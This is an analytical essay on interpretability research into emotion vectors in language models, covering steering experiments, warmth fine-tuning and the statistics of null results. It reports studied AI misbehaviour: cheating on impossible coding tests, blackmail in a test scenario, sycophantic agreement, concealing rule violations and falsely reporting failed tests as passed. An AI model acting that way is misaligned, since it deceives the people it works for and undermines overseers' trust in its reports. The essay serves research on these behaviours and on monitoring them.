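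Their method adds the vector after the model's final layer, so the vector acts directly on the choice of the next word and can affect the model's reasoning only through the words already written. This makes the method a good candidate for changing wording and little else. Researchers could test it on the impossible coding tasks from the Claude experiments, to see whether the text becomes more emotional while cheating stays at its usual rate.

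The vectors need checking first. According to the published formulas, Yong and colleagues subtract the average difference between emotional and neutral replies, which most studies use as the emotion vector, and build their vector from the remaining variation. The steering clearly worked, so their software may differ from the published formulas.

*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) comes closer to testing accuracy, because it steered Gemma 2 9B while the model answered questions. It reports that the answers remained coherent, but coherent answers can be wrong, and the steering changed the answers' content as well as their tone. E-STEER did measure accuracy, and found that steering along emotional dimensions changed both accuracy and tone.

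### Training models to sound warm

The best-known evidence against treating tone as separate from accuracy comes from a fine-tuning study. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, then fine-tuned five models on the result, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o. Warmth is a style, not an emotion, but it includes a lot of emotional language.

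GPT-4o rewrote the replies under instructions to keep every fact unchanged, use caring language and validate the user's feelings. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes these instructions.

The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests:

| Test | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 points |
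| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 points |

The average increase was 7.43 points, after adjusting for differences between tests and models. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and to 11 points when they stated a wrong belief. Some of this extra agreement may be close to what the training taught directly, since validating feelings and validating beliefs often go together in conversation.

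Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase only to 6.99 points. Scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of mathematics, stayed about the same, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. This suggests the training didn't damage the larger models' general abilities. A researcher who used only those two tests would have found a change in tone with almost no change in accuracy. The tests that showed lower accuracy used conversational questions with free-text answers, while MMLU is multiple-choice and leaves little room for warmth to affect the answer.

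Their most important control was "cold" training. They rewrote the same conversations in a direct, unemotional style and trained three of the larger models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models', and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy. But cold replies were also more concise and direct, which might improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to warmth. Training on the original replies would be a more neutral comparison.

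Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, ran this comparison in October 2026. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model on either the original replies or warm rewrites. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model and training data | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MedQA |
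|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original replies | −2 | −9 | −2 |
| Llama, warm replies | −6 | −9 | −3 |
| Qwen, original replies | −5 | −9 | −3 |
| Qwen, warm replies | −9 | −6 | −4 |
| DeepSeek, original replies | −14 | −3 | −10 |
| DeepSeek, warm replies | −5 | −2 | −9 |

Averaged over the nine comparisons, the models lost about 6 points of accuracy whether they were trained on the warm rewrites or the original replies. The warm models scored much higher for empathy on a set of counseling questions. Relative to training on the original replies, warm rewriting therefore produced a single dissociation, in which tone changed but average accuracy hardly did.

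Shi and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests causes most of the damage. This seems right for their models, but it doesn't explain why cold training left the larger models unharmed in the earlier study. Model size may partly explain this, since Llama 8B was already the exception on MMLU and was not among the models that received cold training. The newer study also used about ten times as many conversations and multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, while the earlier one collected free-text answers. Training the larger models on the original, warm and cold replies, then asking them the same open-ended questions, would show which difference matters.

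Training models to be warm may still make them less honest under pressure. In another experiment, with 4,803 training examples that more closely resembled the tests, uniformly warm training lowered scores by 9 to 23 points on MASK, which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. All three models scored higher when the training varied the tone by task, but that training also included firm replies to users who were wrong. MASK had only 125 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

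Prompting for warmth had less predictable effects. The same warm instructions lowered GPT-4o mini's score on TriviaQA from 73% to 62%, but raised Llama's score on GSM8K from 39% to 65%. Shi and colleagues suggest that the detailed instructions helped Llama organize its reasoning. Any long prompt can therefore change accuracy, so a neutral prompt of similar length and detail would be a fairer baseline than a short one.

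### How large an effect a null result can hide

"No significant difference" can mean that tone has no effect or that the test was too small to find one. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in a neutral tone and another 1,000 in an emotional tone, and gets 80% right each time. For accuracy *p* and *n* questions in each run, the margin of error on the difference is

margin = 1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

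The observed difference was zero, with a 95% interval from a loss of about 3.5 percentage points to a gain of about 3.5. For the 200 factual questions used to test the pain vector, the margin of error was about 9 points.

Equivalence testing requires evidence for the claim that nothing changed. Before the experiment, researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter, such as 2 points. They then run two tests, one to rule out a loss of at least 2 points and one to rule out a gain of at least 2 points. Both tests pass if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −2 and +2. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% chance of error.

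In the example, the 90% interval is ±2.9 points, so even identical scores wouldn't establish equivalence. The researchers would need about 6,900 questions in each run to have an 80% chance of establishing it when tone has no effect.

Researchers can measure the difference in accuracy much more precisely by asking the same questions in both tones. Only the questions that the model gets right in one tone and wrong in the other then affect the comparison, and these are usually a small share of the total. If 5% of answers change between right and wrong, the margin of error for 1,000 questions falls from 3.5 percentage points to about 1.4, and the equivalence test needs only about 1,100 questions. Ibrahim and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares the number of changes in each direction, for this kind of paired data.

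Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, got 17 more questions right with the neutral prompt than with the rude one. Kumar and Dobariya found 25 questions that it got right only with the neutral prompt, so it must have gotten eight right only with the rude one.

| | Neutral prompt: right | Neutral prompt: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rude prompt: right | 478 | 8 |
| Rude prompt: wrong | 25 | 59 |

The difference is 3.0 points. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives a 95% interval from −0.9 to 6.9, which includes zero. Pairing the answers narrows the interval to between 1.0 and 4.9. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.005, but these were the best and worst of seven tones. Correcting for all 21 pairs raises the p-value to about 0.1, so even this difference might be due to chance.

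By the same standard, some of the small effects of emotional prompts are convincing evidence of no meaningful effect. If Zhao and colleagues used all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, the results for DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen with an emotional sentence at the start of the prompt would each pass an equivalence test with a margin of 2 percentage points, even without pairing answers by question. GPT-OSS would fail with the angry sentence, which lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points. These models were also already close to perfect accuracy, so their scores could fall much further than they could rise.

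In the comparison between warm and original replies, the warm models were 0.4 points more accurate on average across the nine results in the table, with a rough 95% interval from −1.4 to 2.3. For these models and tests, warm wording is therefore very unlikely to lower accuracy by an average of 7 points. But the interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions, and each row of the table comes from a single fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data can give different scores, so researchers would need to repeat the training several times to know how much of the remaining difference comes from tone.

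## Which explanations fit the dissociations

No single explanation covers every mismatch between emotional wording and behavior in these experiments. More than one of the five main explanations could be true, since a vector might change a model's choices partly by changing the model's wording and partly in some other way.

| Explanation | Why the behavior changes | Account it supports |
|---|---|---|
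| Wording | The model reads its own emotional text and acts on it | Mimicry |
| Character | The model imitates how an emotional person acts as well as talks, including a person who hides the emotion | Mimicry, in a broad form |
| Single state | One state drives both, but wording needs more of it than action does | Internal state |
| Separate pathways | Wording and action have partly different causes inside the model | Either |
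| Other content | The vector carries something besides emotion, such as urgency, persistence or a loss of caution | Either |

### Emotional wording as the cause

The wording explanation fails when the model has no room to write. Steering changed Claude's one-letter choices and Qwen's one-word button choices, though neither model wrote anything emotional first. The explanation also fits poorly with the coding run in which Claude cheated in a level tone. The text in that run did lead to the cheat, but it expressed a plan rather than an emotion. Claude wrote that it might "use a formula" before it used one.

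A model's own wording could still add to an effect that starts elsewhere. Gemma wrote far less distressed text when it couldn't see its earlier replies, and Tak and colleagues found that steering changed Qwen's decisions much less when it answered without a chain of thought.

### Imitating someone who hides an emotion

Behavior without emotional wording is consistent with some forms of mimicry. Human writing often describes people who stay polite while they embezzle, cheat or panic, and a model could learn the composure along with the act. *The Concept Is Not the State*, a blog essay on the Claude experiments, makes this argument about the emotion deflection vectors. It says that the training text describes in detail how people conceal their feelings, so a model that conceals need not have a feeling to hide. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret those vectors in much the same way. However, the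 essay misdescribes the coding experiment when it says that the researchers kept Claude's output polite while they amplified desperation. The researchers only added the desperation vector and observed that the tone stayed level.

The character explanation fits different results too easily. If Claude panics and blackmails someone, a defender can say it is imitating a panicking person, and if it cheats calmly, a composed one. To make a prediction, the defender has to say beforehand which character the model will play.

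*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) makes the role-play explanation easier to test by separating two kinds. In situational role-play, something in the prompt leads the model to play a part for a while, even if nobody asked it to. In persona-selection role-play, the apparent emotions belong to the Assistant character that post-training produced. Researchers could test for situational role-play by asking a model to play a sad character and checking whether the mechanisms resemble those behind its unprompted sadness. They could test for persona selection by pushing the model out of its Assistant character and checking whether its apparent emotions change.

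When Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma an evil persona, their preference probe scored harmful responses above benign ones, as persona selection would predict. But in experiments by Tak and colleagues, steering Qwen toward sadness and prompting it to be sad moved its choices in opposite directions, so steering doesn't simply start the same role-play as a prompt.

Sofroniew and colleagues accept much of the character explanation. They extracted emotion vectors from dialogues between a human and an assistant, then replaced the speaker labels with "Person 1" and "Person 2" and got nearly the same vectors. Claude therefore seems to represent its own character's emotions with the same machinery it uses for anyone else's. They object only to calling this "just" character simulation, because Claude does all its work by playing the Assistant, so whatever it uses to model characters also affects what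 it does. In its summary of the study, Anthropic compares Claude to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

On this reading, the character explanation and the internal-state account are nearly the same, since both include an internal variable that influences words and actions. The steering results contradict only the narrow mimicry account, which includes no such variable. Zare points out that steering can't distinguish between the two remaining accounts, because a concept inherited from human text would influence a model's output by helping it predict text. Zare would see evidence of the model's own emotion if the representation tracked the system's operational history in a way that human emotion concepts couldn't fully explain. The rise in Claude's "desperate" reading when it had used 501,000 tokens is not enough, since people also write desperately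 about running out of time.

### One state with two thresholds

A single state explains the coding transcripts well if cheating has a lower threshold than emotional wording. But a study of three open models makes a fixed threshold for cheating less likely. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had the models write stories without any cheating in which everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, went well or badly. They subtracted the average activations for the two kinds of story to get a "task badness" vector.

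They then tracked the reading for this vector while Qwen3.6-27B worked on impossible coding tasks. In 85% of the runs where Qwen cheated, the reading was higher just before the cheat than ten to twenty turns earlier. But 73% of the runs without cheating also reached the level at which Qwen cheated in the other runs. The state seems to make cheating more likely without triggering it at any particular level. The single-state explanation could still hold if the threshold varies from run to run, but allowing this makes the explanation harder to refute.

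### Claude's results on one curve

If a single variable controls both wording and behavior, and each changes in only one direction as the variable increases, then plotting one against the other must give a single curve that never reverses direction. Claude's results on the list-summation task fit such a curve. Adding "desperate" raises cheating to 100% without changing the wording, while subtracting "calm" instead produces the same rate of cheating with more emotional wording. But because both interventions reach the 100% ceiling, the test could not have detected a difference in their effects on cheating.

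The blackmail test is more informative, because the rates are below the ceiling. The table orders its conditions by how emotional the reasoning appeared to be:

| Steering | Emotion in the reasoning | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Away from "nervous" | Cool, with few moral reservations | Above 22% |
| None | Usually some concern | 22% |
| Toward "desperate" | Frantic | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | Panicked | 66% |

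From the first row to the second, expressed emotion rises and blackmail falls. From the second row to the third, both rise. A single variable that affects each measure in only one direction could not produce this reversed association. The reversal is better evidence than the drop in blackmail under strong anger, which appeared with only one vector and arose partly because exposing the affair was not counted as blackmail.

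Strong anger may also disrupt the model's output. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering toward anger produced garbled profanity, while steering toward joy left the text fluent. Claude still wrote a complete email at the highest dose of anger, so its output had not broken down to that extent.

The reversal in the table depends on readings of a few transcripts. Nobody scored the wording, and the first two rows may differ more in moral language than in emotion. If blind scoring confirmed the reversal, it would rule out explanations based on a single quantity, such as "how emotional Claude is". It would not rule out one state with two dimensions, such as desperation and nervousness, because a reversal can show that more than one variable is involved but not that the variables belong to separate systems.

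The last two rows may show a second reversal, since emotion rises while blackmail falls by six points, but the experiment was too small to confirm it. An 80% chance of detecting a true six-point gap would require about 930 runs per condition, and the same chance of detecting the five-point gap at full strength on the coding tasks would require about 1,400.

In a less demanding test, researchers would adjust the doses until adding "desperate" and subtracting "calm" each produced cheating in about 60% of runs. If one variable controls both cheating and emotional wording, equal cheating rates in the middle of the range mean that the variable has the same value in both conditions, so the wording should be equally emotional too. If instead 10% of responses were emotional in one condition and 40% in the other, the gap would be about five standard errors with 100 runs per condition. Confirming that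 the cheating rates match would take several hundred runs.

The Qwen results show that it is practical to match two vectors by how much they increase cheating. On a task where Qwen normally cheated in 41% of runs, adding the task badness vector raised the rate to 87%, and adding a desperation vector raised it to 83%. Resignation language also increased with task badness, as when Qwen wrote "I've been going in circles". Lower doses would keep both rates further from the ceiling, and blind judges could then compare the tone.

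A difference in wording could still come from the vectors' direct effects on vocabulary. Steering only while Claude reads the failed test, and stopping before it writes, would remove most of those effects.

### Partly separate pathways

Partly separate causes for wording and action would explain why many interventions change one more than the other. Deflection vectors seem to change whether a character admits an emotion, but had little effect on blackmail. Warm training changed the tone of three models without lowering their average accuracy compared with ordinary training. In Ferrara's experiments, the pain vector changed the models' choices, but the models almost never named pain when asked.

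None of these results shows a double dissociation between emotional wording and the same behavior in one model. The deflection result has no tone scores, the warmth studies gave the models no chance to misbehave, and a self-report is not the same as emotional wording.

The explanations also differ on where in the network wording and action separate. Both might depend on one state in the middle of the network, with a later step controlling how much of it is expressed. Or they might depend on different variables from the start. Training only Gemma's last 20 layers barely reduced its distress, which suggests that more than a late filter controls expression. Researchers could locate the split by steering one layer at a time and measuring both tone and cheating. If there is a shared state, steering with one vector would change both at some layers and affect them differently at later ones.

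### Urgency, persistence and caution

A vector's label comes from the stories used to make it, so a "desperate" vector may also encode features that desperate situations share. If Peiris is right that emotion vectors encode kinds of situation, steering with "desperate" indirectly changes how Claude represents a situation, such as an agent running out of options.

Peiris's main evidence is weaker than the proposal. Peiris treats cheating in a composed tone as evidence against an emotion as the cause, because a model driven by desperation should look desperate. But people can be desperate quietly, and separate thresholds for affecting tone and behavior would give the same result. Peiris also reverses the finding at one point, writing that steering toward desperation changed the tone but not the outcome. Finally, Peiris finds it anomalous for an emotion that Claude Mythos Preview's "satisfied"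 reading rose while it presented a false proof, though people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

Better evidence comes from different vectors that have similar effects. "Paranoid" is an emotion and "perfectionist" is a character trait, but steering toward either made Mythos Preview deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. Both might make the model act as if it were in a situation that calls for care.

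Peiris suggests running the emotion probes on episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed a rule violation. Anthropic had analyzed these episodes with a sparse autoencoder and found active features for concealment and strategic manipulation. If the emotion readings stayed flat, emotion-based monitoring would miss this kind of behavior. But that result wouldn't show that desperation is only a proxy in the coding tasks, where steering changes the outcome.

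Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tested the alternatives more directly, by subtracting different vectors at the same strength on a task where Qwen normally cheated in 97% of runs:

| Vector subtracted | Cheating |
|---|---|
| Random | No change |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

Subtracting the nostalgia vector reduced cheating almost as much as subtracting the two vectors for difficulty, even though nostalgia has no obvious connection to coding. A drop to about 80% is therefore weak evidence that a vector's content matters. Subtracting the desperation vector reduced cheating more than that, and subtracting the task badness vector reduced it even more.

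The team concludes that task badness has a larger effect than desperation only when subtracted, since adding either one gave similar rates. But this difference between subtracting and adding is partly an effect of the percentage scale. It is smaller in log-odds, where desperation had 74% of the effect of task badness when subtracted and 86% when added.

The team split task badness into a "mood" part, which lies within the space of 53 emotion vectors, and a "task" part, which is everything else. The mood part made up only 34% of the squared length. But when the researchers rescaled both parts to the same length, subtracting the mood part cut cheating to 33%, while subtracting the task part cut it only to 70%. This is the best evidence so far against the idea that emotion vectors work only by standing in for a description of the task. Peiris could reply that the 53 emotion vectors also contain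 information about the situation, which the split can't rule out.

Persistence, another possible factor, changed in an unexpected direction. Adding task badness made Qwen give up on honest fixes sooner, and subtracting it made Qwen keep submitting them until it reached the limit. In both cases, Qwen recognized that the tests contradicted each other.

Loss of caution fits some of Claude's results, such as its confident blackmail when researchers subtracted "nervous", but it doesn't explain the effects of "calm" in general. Adding "calm" reduced cheating and blackmail in Sonnet 4.5, but Sofroniew and colleagues found that it also increased sycophancy, as did adding "happy" or "loving". When a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters, Claude normally disagreed politely, but with "loving" added it called the paintings "a profound gift of presence and love made visible". If "calm"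 simply made Claude more careful, it should have made Claude less likely to go along with claims like this.

A large negative dose may also reduce cheating by impairing the model's understanding of the test result. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues doubled the dose of the task-badness vector they subtracted, Qwen stopped cheating. In 13 of 20 runs, however, it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even right after a message that it had failed. Claude never cheated on the list-summation task when researchers subtracted "desperate", but that result needs a check of whether Claude still acknowledged the failed test. If it did, the vector affected its choice rather than its understanding.

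The results also vary by model. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the task badness vector lowered cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it didn't raise the rate. In Gemma 4 31B, steering worked on impossible coding tasks but not on a business task whose instructions didn't say clearly whether copying a competitor's file was allowed. The vector may matter only when a model detects that it is breaking a rule.

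### Emotion readings that follow the text

Claude's emotion readings mostly change with the sentence it is reading, whereas a person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Researchers looked for a persistent emotional state of the Assistant and did not find one. Claude can still retrieve an emotion from earlier text. Sofroniew and colleagues found that when a passage mentions a calm person and an upset one, and later refers to one of them as "her", the reading for that person's emotion rises again in the later layers.

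The internal-state account is compatible with this only in a weaker form. The state would have to be a variable that Claude recomputes as it writes, partly from the earlier conversation, rather than a mood that continues beneath the text and affects everything Claude does. Sofroniew and colleagues argue that persistence may be the wrong thing to expect, since a brain needs ongoing activity to maintain a state, while a transformer can look back at any earlier token.

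Claude's frantic reasoning and its polite email to Kyle come from different parts of the text, so each has its own reading. A calm reading during the email would not mean that Claude was hiding its earlier panic. To compare wording with action fairly, researchers need to measure the state at the point where the model decides.

A rising reading doesn't prove persistence either. In Qwen, task badness rose over the ten turns before a cheat, then fell nearly to the level of solvable tasks. This could be pressure that builds up and is then relieved, but the rise could also occur if Qwen re-estimates how badly the task is going at each turn, because each turn adds another failed test to the conversation.

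Steering hides this difference because it keeps the vector active. In the blackmail test, researchers added the "desperate" vector throughout, which gave Claude a constant state that it doesn't seem to maintain by itself. In Qwen, the effective doses were also about ten times the natural rise before a cheat. The steering results therefore probably overstate how much these states contribute to ordinary misbehavior. An experiment closer to the natural process would add the vector only to the tokens that report a failure, then test whether the later decision changes. If blocking attention to those tokens removed the effect, Claude would be retrieving the state from earlier text.

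### Whether "functional emotion" is the right name

Goldenberg and Gross published the most direct critique of the Claude study in June 2026. They ask whether Claude's representations serve two functions that emotions serve in people: interpreting a situation in context, and reorganizing how the whole system processes information in response. They don't require Claude to have feelings, a face or a body.

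They find partial support on interpretation, because Claude's readings respond flexibly to the meaning of a conversation. But Claude has one consistent vector for each emotion, while a large review of brain imaging found no consistent brain region for each. To them, a consistent fear vector looks more like knowledge of the concept of fear.

This objection is weaker than it looks because each vector is an average over many stories, and averaging produces a single direction however much the stories vary. The researchers could measure that variation by comparing the activations for individual fear stories, including stories about different fears.

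Goldenberg and Gross call the evidence for reorganization mixed, but their argument fits better with the conclusion that there is none. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. Claude, however, performs the same fixed sequence of computations regardless of its emotion readings, and they think the vectors change the output only as any other feature of the context would.

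Even though a transformer runs a fixed sequence of computations, an emotion vector could redirect its attention, because how strongly it attends to each earlier token depends on its activations. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't measure whether this happens. Models can also write more or less before making a decision. Steering Mythos Preview toward positive emotions made it deliberate less before destructive actions, and task badness made Qwen abandon honest attempts sooner. These effects could count as the changes in speed and motivation that Goldenberg and Gross want to see, but they would also want the changes to last without steering and to appear in several processes at once.

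Anthropic claims less than the phrase "functional emotions" suggests. Sofroniew and colleagues recommend reading their results as evidence that models represent emotion concepts and that these representations influence behavior. Goldenberg and Gross agree with nearly all of that, but disagree about whether it is enough to call the result an emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues think the distinction may not matter for understanding what a model does. Anthropic's summary defends words such as "desperate" because they refer to a measurable pattern with known effects.

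In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust takes a similar view, comparing functional emotion to a laptop's memory, which stores and retrieves information without any experience of remembering. Rust regards Claude's emotion equivalents as useful for solving problems, citing a session in which the "desperate" reading rose when Claude noticed its token budget and decided to be efficient. That example shows only a correlation, since nobody steered Claude in that session and it might have made the same decision just from reading the budget.
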